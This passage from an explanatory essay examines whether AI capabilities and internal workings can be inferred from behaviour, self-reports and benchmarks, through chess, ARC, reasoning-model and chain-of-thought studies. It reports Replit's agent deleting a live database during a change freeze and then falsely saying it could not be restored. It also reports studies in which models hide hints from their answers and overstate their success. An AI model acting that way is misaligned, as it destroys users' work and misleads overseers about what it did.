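Epoch's summary of the written reasons mentions no argument from next-token prediction, memorised text or a missing world model. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some participants wrote that the tasks looked hard but did not extend the trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might alarm people. Many assumed revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew nearly fivefold. The only reasons about how the systems work concerned training. Several people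 raised their forecasts because they thought programming tasks would suit the new reasoning models, and their SWE-bench forecasts were slightly too high.

These errors therefore have other explanations. The participants were also unlikely to believe dismissive stories, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A survey of sceptics might produce different results.

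People can also misjudge the pace of progress without having a mechanism in mind. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster who had extended METR's trend to a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 concluded that this was too low after a new model reached about 12 hours early in the year. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

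### Proofs that nobody had written

The claim that models only recombine text they have seen is harder to test, because its supporters rarely name a result that would refute it. Mathematics offers one of the cleaner tests, because a new proof is by definition absent from the training data, and mathematicians or a computer can check it.

In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps, and computer scientists' standard assumption was that no method could do substantially better. They made the same assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points, which took about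 n³ steps. The paper refutes both assumptions, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The speed-up is tiny, but a system that could only repeat the consensus of its training text would have kept repeating the assumptions.

Two months later, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (an extension of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero vector alone, into itself. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace, and proof-checking software confirmed a formal version of the proof.

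These results refute the claim if "recombine" means that a model can produce only what its sources already contain. The claim may well be true if it means that a model builds new arguments from familiar techniques, but most human proofs do the same, so it puts no useful limit on what models can do. The results also provide little evidence about how often such attempts fail or how much the surrounding search and checking contributed.

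### Forecasts that were too high

Reasoning from what a system does can also lead to overestimates. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The reasoning was that networks learn to recognise patterns from labelled images, and reading scans consists of recognising patterns.

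Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The forecast only partly meets the standard, because it mixed a claim about a skill with advice about a profession. Even a correct account of how networks learn from images could not have supported the advice, since radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis.

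Alexander had made such a mistake too. Vitor, challenging him in 2022, recalled that Alexander had expected models with 100 trillion parameters (weights) by about that time. Naam found that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario forecasting very rapid progress, implied horizons more than 100 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and Google.

### Which forecasts people remember

A list of famous failed predictions cannot show how often people who reason from mechanism are wrong. Predictions such as LeCun's remark about GPT-5000 circulate because they failed, and Alexander wrote about the bet at length because he won it. Correct predictions that a model will still fail get much less attention. Anyone who had bet against the image models at the end of 2023 would have won, for example. McCoy and colleagues' prediction that models would do worse when the right answer is an improbable text also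 held up, at least in its direction.

The wording of the forecasts adds to the bias. A forecast that models will never do something can be proved wrong but not right, so every such forecast that has been resolved must have failed.

People also count descriptions as forecasts. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* later used it as an example of failures that bigger models overcome. In one case, GPT-2 answered "five" when asked for the total after one trophy was added to two on a table. The list described GPT-2 accurately, and it became a forecast only when combined with a claim about what later models would need. In a later exchange on Astral Codex Ten, one commenter defended a 2022 claim that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve problems with hallucination and reasoning. Developers changed the training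 methods while they enlarged the models, so nobody can say whether scaling alone would have solved those problems.

A better record would begin with forecasts from people on both sides, collected before the outcomes were known and including those since forgotten. Each would state a probability, a deadline, the mechanism behind it, and the tools and written reasoning that the model may use. The tasks would stay private until the test, or evaluators would draw new ones of the same kind, which would address Marcus's objection about public prompts. The same people would also forecast related tasks on which their theory places no limit, to separate the theory's effect from general pessimism. If the mechanism-based forecasts then scored worse than a simple extension of the trend, and worse specifically on the tasks that the theory ruled out, it would be fair to attribute the errors to the theory.

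## Does a success or failure reveal a part inside the model?

When a language model fails at a task, observers often conclude that it lacks some part, such as an internal picture of the chessboard. When a model succeeds unexpectedly, they may conclude that its developer added one, such as a chess engine. These conclusions affect capability assessments because they also change what people should expect from the model on other tasks. A model without any picture of the board should fail at everything that needs one, however people prompt it. And if an engine chooses a model's chess moves, we can learn almost nothing from its games about what else the model can do.

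### A chess player among the chatbots

The programmer Slatton (2023) reported that GPT-4 could not play chess. It lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even when Slatton described the board and had it reason in steps. Then, in September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a text instead of taking turns in a chat. The new model played at around 1,800 Elo, typical of a good club player, and beat the chess engine Stockfish on a setting rated 1,700. Slatton withdrew the general claim and blamed the post-training that turns models into chat assistants. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post that had put ChatGPT's level at around 1,000 Elo, now opens with a note that it understated the ability.

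In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested 13 models against Stockfish on its lowest setting. An old completion model did well, and the others, including the newer GPT-4o, played terribly. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) introduced these results with the claim that a language model has "no concept of board state", then reported in the same paragraph that the completion model had done well.

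Many developers thought they knew the reason. In crescit_eundo's Hacker News discussion, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, the user scott_w suspected that the model recognised chess notation and passed the game to an engine, which would make its play unimpressive. Another user suggested that OpenAI had added special treatment for chess to win a benchmark and had not bothered to carry it over to later models.

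### Evidence against an engine

An ordinary chess engine picks its move from the current position, so it makes almost no difference how the players got there. More than a year before the argument on Hacker News, the security researcher Carlini (2023) tested whether this was true of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in *Playing chess with large language models*. Carlini gave the model thousands of chess puzzles, each with the full list of moves from the original game. A program then found a different list of moves, legal but absurd, that led to the same position. The model solved about half as many puzzles when given the absurd moves.

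Carlini suggested that the model may have treated the strange moves as a sign of weak players and predicted a weak player's reply, or that the moves may have disrupted its representation of the board. Neither would happen in a chess engine. The model also copied the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. Copying it is one of the worst possible replies, but it is common among people who are joking.

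Dynomight added that a link to an engine would be fragile and that everyone at OpenAI would know about it. A Hacker News user called derefr replied that the model might instead switch to a second language model, or to an add-on set of weights, that OpenAI had trained mostly on chess. Either would still be sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the history of the game. derefr agreed that this idea was probably wrong too. Carlini's puzzles count against an engine because we can predict how an engine would handle them, but they could not have ruled out derefr's idea, because "a special chess part" implies no definite result.

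### What closed the gap, and what did not

In a follow-up a week later, Dynomight nearly closed the gap by changing GPT-4o's prompt. According to Willison, the two changes that helped most were including three examples of a list of moves followed by a legal reply, and having GPT-4o repeat the whole game before giving its next move. Repeating the game let GPT-4o continue an unbroken game record, as a completion model does. Similarly, researchers who fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on chess found that it learned much better from a game written as one block of moves than from the same moves split into chat messages.

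GPT-4o's poor games therefore did not show that it lacked the ability to play. Its improvement after three examples also cast doubt on the engine story, since nobody had supposed that OpenAI had connected an engine to GPT-4o that the examples switched on.

The prompts explain only part of the gap. *rauno's shortform*, a LessWrong post, lists Dynomight's original hypotheses, including that chat training destroys the skill and that OpenAI had used more chess games. Chat training can't be the whole explanation, because other companies' models played about as badly before it as after it. Willison points out that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those of players rated 1,800 or higher, which would help explain why OpenAI's models had an advantage. But OpenAI has not published the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and outsiders can't separate the effect of the data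 from that of chat training without a completion version of GPT-4o, which they can't access.

### Illegal moves and the missing board

In July 2026, the blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) drew the opposite inference. It presented an argument, written by Claude, that leading models play illegal chess moves because they have no adequate internal model of the board. The full version of the argument, *ChessBench* (2026), takes its name and numbers from a benchmark by the engineer Benjamin Brumfield. It calls the result close to direct evidence of "next-token pattern-matching without a world model".

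The benchmark's coherence score is the share of a model's moves that are legal, multiplied by the share of its games that contain no illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915. If the model makes 40 moves in a game and its errors are independent, a share m of legal moves gives a coherence of m × m⁴⁰. A score of 0.915 then implies m ≈ 0.998, or about one illegal move in 460. A system probably could not choose legal moves this consistently without keeping track of the pieces in some way, though it may do so imperfectly.

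*ChessBench* also treats the models' weak play as a consequence of their illegal moves, but its own results fit this explanation poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1,149 Elo, with a coherence of only 0.810, while GPT-5.4 was rated 1,029. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher ran hundreds of games for *Debunking the Chessboard* and found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1,750 Elo even though 16% of its games included an illegal move. People who understand the board also sometimes make illegal moves. At the 2017 World Blitz Championship, the grandmaster Ernesto Inarkiev answered a check from Magnus Carlsen with one. People do this far less often than the models, but nobody took it as proof that Inarkiev had no picture of the board.

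The main evidence in *ChessBench* is that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. With the list, the model no longer has to work out which moves are legal, but the list does not tell it where the pieces are. *ChessBench* concedes that the model may therefore be failing to work out which moves are legal, rather than failing to remember the position. The model also failed to make a legal move 27% of the time even with the list, which is another problem for the argument. Copying a move from a list requires no knowledge of chess, so those failures probably have another cause, such as the format of the prompt.

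### Whether o1 and o3 ran a search

When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 appeared in September 2024, many observers similarly supposed that an added search procedure ran alongside the language model. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use one called Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out branching sequences of moves, estimates how good each position is, and spends more effort on the promising branches. OpenAI had said that o1 did better when it spent more computation on a question, as one would expect if it used search.

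François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, made the best-known version of this argument in December 2024. OpenAI's o3 had just scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computation, while GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Chollet wrote that o3's core mechanism "appears to be natural language program search", perhaps guided by a separate model that evaluated the candidates, and compared it to AlphaZero's method. He presented this as speculation, but people often repeated it without saying so.

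The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a simpler account the same day. He described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and credited o3's progress to more of that training. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a detailed report on how it trained R1. It rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for following a format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought became longer and began to include checks and fresh starts. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

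DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, without success. A text can continue in far more ways than a board game can, and the researchers could not train a good enough model to judge unfinished reasoning. They added that their failure did not prove that the method can't work.

DeepSeek's results show that a model can reach o1's level without a separate search program, so o1's performance was never good evidence that it had one. The results can't show what OpenAI did, and McAleese's statement is better evidence of that. Chollet was partly right, because a chain of thought that tries an approach, rejects it and tries another is a kind of search, though the model carries it out by writing text. The ARC test run also added a procedure that was not part of the model's weights, in which o3 produced six answers per puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the expensive one, and software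 combined them.

Anyone who thought o1 depended on a secret search system would have expected competitors to need years to reproduce it, but DeepSeek took about four months.

### Tests that assume how a model succeeds

A benchmark can contain a story of this kind, because its designers have to decide what a correct answer indicates. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that OpenAI had damaged the model's mathematical ability.

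Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. If a share π of the numbers are prime, accuracy is

π × (accuracy on primes) + (1 − π) × (accuracy on composites),

and with π = 1 the second term vanishes. A model that always answers "prime" gets 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" gets 0%, although neither can tell them apart. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. In their view, the model's habit had changed and its ability had not.

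Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. Always giving the same answer could not produce 84% on a balanced set, so the March version may have had some real ability under their prompt. They attributed part of the decline to the June version being less likely to write out its reasoning when asked. The decline in performance therefore doesn't show what the June version could have done with another prompt. Their programming test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code.

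The Winograd Schema Challenge depended on a more carefully considered assumption. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. One of its questions is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because only one word differs, Levesque and his colleagues expected that counting which words occur together would not help, and that a system would need common sense and some form of thinking.

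At a competition in 2016, the best program got 58% right. By 2019, language models fine-tuned on similar questions exceeded 90%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* accepts that machines had beaten the test but denies that they had acquired common sense. Ernest Davis, one of the challenge's designers, wrote it with colleagues. Separate evidence from 2021 supports that denial. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only if a model got both sentences of a pair right, several models without special training fell to about chance. The designers' original mistake was to assume that only one kind of mechanism could produce the answers.

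### Similar scores from different machines

Chollet designed the first ARC test, published in 2019, to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". People might expect systems that do equally well on these tests to work in similar ways.

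A success or failure does not reveal a part inside the model, because very different systems can solve the same kind of puzzle. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned only from ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, and outscored many large language models. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about the same share as the third-best entry of 2025 solved on the private set.

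*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85%, the grand prize threshold, on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It combined an open model with independent agents that wrote and tested programs, another agent that revised their answers, and a lot of engineering to fit everything onto limited hardware. Frieder concludes that no single component accounts for the result.

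ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent into a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, means it to measure exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score was 0.51% at the launch and still only 7.78% in July. An observer could easily have decided that language models lacked a planner or a way to learn the rules of a new world. But the same models did far better when engineers changed the harness:

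| Model | Original conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.33% | 95.35%, in a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test it |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 100%, in NVIDIA's agent system |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, carrying forward only notes it chose to keep | 99.9%, with its earlier reasoning preserved |

The first row overstates the gain somewhat, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) credits the gain in the second row to the design of the whole system. The third row is the most informative, because the new harness contained no planner and no extra knowledge about the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the harness preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings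 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level under the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

Much of the models' apparent inability to plan therefore came from the loss of their earlier reasoning. The lower scores are still accurate for anyone who uses the models without those settings. ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact logical rules in its own shorthand. Concluding from this behavior that the network contains a separate symbolic reasoner would repeat the mistake of treating a behavior as proof of an internal part.

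### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on increasingly hard versions of the same puzzles. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help. Many readers took these results as proof that the models could not really reason.

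Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as its first author. Lawsen later said it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve attention.

One explanation was that the models ran out of tokens. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. At about ten tokens a move, fifteen disks would take roughly 330,000 tokens, but the Apple team allowed only 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one. The token limit can't explain failures at eight or ten disks, however, because even ten disks would take only about 10,000 tokens. The scoring may explain some of those failures, because a single wrong move made the whole answer count as wrong.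 To solve the ten-disk puzzle half the time, a model would need an error rate below about one in 1,500 moves.

The other objection was that some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross by boat under restrictions on who may be left together. With a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team counted the models' answers in these cases as failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests with only solvable versions, and the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers reduced the demands on output.

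The replies therefore remove the most dramatic evidence, but the models are still weak at carrying out long procedures by hand. That weakness is compatible with knowing the procedure, as the programs showed. Most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves if they had no pegs or paper.

### When only the workflow changes

The way people use a model can hide an ability as effectively as a prompt can. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. Anyone who saw only the two groups of doctors compared might have concluded that the model had little diagnostic skill.

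A later trial used the same cases and scoring but reorganised the work. The doctor and the AI system assessed each case independently, and the system then synthesised the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the workflow because, in Lin's account, the model was the same. The trials had different participants, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than randomly assigning doctors to one workflow or the other would have. But the 2024 trial alone shows that a team's score can fail to reflect what its model can do.

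### Controls for the missing board

To find out whether a model lacks a skill, an evaluator has to separate that skill from everything else the test requires. The claim about the missing chessboard makes a good example, because playing a move combines three jobs: keeping track of the pieces, working out which moves are legal, and choosing one. An evaluator could take a few hundred positions from real games and give each to the model in several forms:

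| What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| The moves so far, with a question such as which piece is on e4 | Track the pieces |
| The moves so far | Track the pieces, find the legal moves and choose one |
| The moves and a diagram of the current position | Find the legal moves and choose one |
| The moves, the diagram and a list of legal moves | Choose one |

If the model has lost track of the board, it should give wrong answers about the squares in the same positions where it plays illegal moves, and giving it the diagram should prevent most of those moves. If it answers correctly about the squares but still moves illegally, it is failing to work out which moves are legal. *playing chess with gpt*, a web page where readers can try a chess program, claims that an advanced model plays legal and fairly competent moves when the software supplies the current board each turn.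 That fits the first explanation, but the page doesn't compare these results with the same model playing without the board.

Several further controls would make the results easier to interpret. The evaluator should try more than one prompt format, including Dynomight's examples and repetition, and draw several answers for each position. Extra text can make a model play worse, as Dynomight found when GPT-4o was given a list of legal moves, so some trials should include an irrelevant list of the same length. Other trials should have the model pick an item from a list unrelated to chess, to measure how often it fails at copying alone. Carlini's absurd move sequences that reach the same position would test whether unusual histories disrupt the model's tracking of the board. It would also help to have people play from the written moves alone, since they usually have a board in front of them.

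### Evidence that would justify inferring a part

A result supports the existence of a part only if the result would be less likely without that part. A good game of chess is weak evidence that a model uses a chess engine, because a model trained on enough good games could play it too. The evidence would be much stronger if the model always chose the same move in the same position, whatever the game's history or the prompt's wording, and if its moves matched those of a known engine at a fixed strength. Records of the requests that OpenAI's servers sent during the game could settle the question directly.

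To show that a model lacks a part, failures must persist across prompts, formats, repeated attempts and harnesses, and must also appear in other tasks that depend on the same part. GPT-4o's poor chess and the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 did not meet this standard, because modest changes removed most of the failure. The difficulty with long Tower of Hanoi solutions persists after some changes but not others, which suggests a narrower weakness than an inability to reason.

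Even thorough controls can't show how a skill is organised within the weights, because the same behaviour could come from one compact mechanism or from thousands of small rules spread across the network. To justify saying that the model has a part for the skill, researchers would have to find the corresponding activity, disable or alter it, and show that the skill changes as predicted while unrelated skills remain intact.

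## Can the workings be read from what a model says or how it behaves in use?

Few people who judge a model run controls like these. More often they ask the model about itself, or use it every day and notice when it seems to change. They can learn about the model this way, but its answers and habits usually fit several explanations of what is happening inside it.

### Asking the model about itself

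When someone asks a model what it can do or why it made a mistake, it answers the way it answers any other question, by continuing the text in its context. Most of its training data is older than the product it runs in, and the harness may not describe the product's features, so the answer may be a guess based on how similar software usually works. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that even a correct answer may not come from self-examination. A model may call itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to.

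In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted the live database during a freeze on changes. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reprinted, Replit then assured him that it could not restore the database because the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin later found that the restore function, rollback, worked.

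The Stack observed that Lemkin seemed to have believed the model, although Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reversed database changes. But the guide referred to the "development environment" and the agent had deleted production data, so it might have taken trying the rollback, rather than reading the guide, to find out whether it would work. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

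Whether a backup exists is a fact about Replit's servers, so even a model with perfect knowledge of its own network could have been wrong about it.

Models do somewhat better at predicting their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), researchers asked agents that had finished a task how likely they were to have succeeded. Gemini's estimates averaged 77%, but it had succeeded 22% of the time. Telling agents to look for bugs in their work tended to produce the most accurate estimates, though these were still too high.

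### Whether the chain of thought states what drove the answer

Even a chain of thought, which feeds into the answer, can leave out what influenced the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

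In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied the same design to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of such cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. A model's family and training method were better predictors of how often it acknowledged hints than its size was.

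A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the admission in their answers. A less dramatic explanation is that the models weren't asked what influenced them. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

These rates are less certain than they look. In other work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that mentioning the hint doesn't prove the hint influenced the answer, because a model may work out its answer independently and compare it with the hint only at the end.

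A chain of thought can be useful even when it is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. Many developers who replied on Hacker News to Boris Cherny (bcherny), who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wanted to see the model's reasoning. One said they often learned from it that a prompt was missing an instruction. Another said they had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing. A chain of thought is good evidence that a model produced the considerations written there, but poor evidence that nothing else affected what it did.

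### Testing introspection

To check a model's report about its internal state, researchers need to know what that state was, so Lindsey put a known state into a Claude model. He recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt about one word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity on prompts about other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking it whether it detected an injected thought.

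With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own output. The released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so the injections were not just pushing it toward agreement. Lindsey warns that other details in a report, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", may be invented.

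In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked about it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that word, the model said the word was intentional. Its explanation did depend on its internal activity, but changing that activity could make it claim to have intended a word it had not produced.

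Training and wording strongly affect these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Google's open model Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of weak injections. After the researchers removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. Before post-training, the model claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection raised the probability of a "yes" answer from 0.2% to 0.3% when researchers asked plainly, but accuracy reached 84% with other prompts.

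Researchers disagree about whether this is self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some information the records didn't contain. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites tests of linguistic judgments in which the apparent advantage of self-report came largely from similarity between models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) raises the possibility that models detect only that something is abnormal, since they can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a change to their input.

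A model's silence about an internal state is not informative either. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes inducing what it calls a pain state, which changed a model's behaviour and could be detected in its activity as it formed an answer. The model could also be trained to name the state without error. Yet none of the paper's ways of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

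The positive results concern artificial changes to a network, and they are unreliable even there. They give no reason to trust what a model says about how hard it is reasoning or whether its developer has changed a setting.

### Suspected throttling in 2025

Judging a model by its everyday behaviour avoids relying on what it says about itself, but behaviour is hard to interpret for other reasons. In August 2025, developers began sharing examples of Claude writing worse code and contradicting itself. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the model or had quietly replaced it. In a technical report that September, Anthropic traced the decline to three infrastructure faults, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

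One was a routing error that began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer context windows. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

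On August 25, a faulty server configuration began giving high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and programs could contain obvious errors. A software update at about the same time exposed a fault in the step that picks out the most probable tokens, so the system sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic did not say what share of requests these two faults affected.

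Users were right that Claude had been getting worse, and Anthropic's own checks had missed it. But the causes the company found did not include a smaller model or deliberate rationing, and it denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

### Claude Code in 2026

Complaints returned in early 2026, mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, traced them to three changes in the harness and related settings:

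| Change | In effect | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium, to shorten long waits | March 4 to April 7 | "Slightly lower intelligence" on most tasks in internal tests |
| A caching bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools; no score given |
| An instruction to be brief, with a limit of 100 words for most final answers | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

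To save time, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The caching bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, so the record of what Claude had done remained, but more and more of the reasoning behind it was lost. A developer who started a new session for every task would never have encountered the bug, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated spending more time in such old sessions than in new ones, and had 11 of them open.

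The changes affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a single broad decline. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first, partly because an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed hid the caching bug in most of its tests. It reported that the API, which developers use to send requests directly to the models, was unaffected.

### What the logs showed

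Many users had read a much more detailed explanation before that one appeared. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the GitHub version of this audit to Stella Laurenzo.

Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's reasoning in March, so the analysis estimated the length of each block of reasoning from its signature, a string of characters that came with it. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. On this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, a drop of 67%, and to about 600 after March 12. The number of files Claude read per edit also fell, from 6.6 to 2.0.

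In the analysis, the author inferred that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load. On Hacker News, the author also alleged that the company had hidden the reasoning so that subscribers would not notice.

Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. The analysis's dates support part of this, because most of the drop came before the reasoning disappeared from view. But most of the drop also came before March 4, when the earliest change listed in Anthropic's April report was made. Cherny named a more likely cause, a new default called adaptive thinking, which since February 9 had let the model decide how long to reason. After reading five transcripts from another user, he found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, even though the user had chosen high effort. Anthropic's report does not list adaptive thinking among the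 causes, so the logs were more informative than the report on this point.

The evidence for rationing by load was much weaker. After the reasoning disappeared from view, the median signature was 8.8 times as long in the highest hour of the day as in the lowest, up from 2.6 times before. But the two highest hours contained only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning, and without them the ratio was again about 2.6. Estimated reasoning was also shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what users had suspected.

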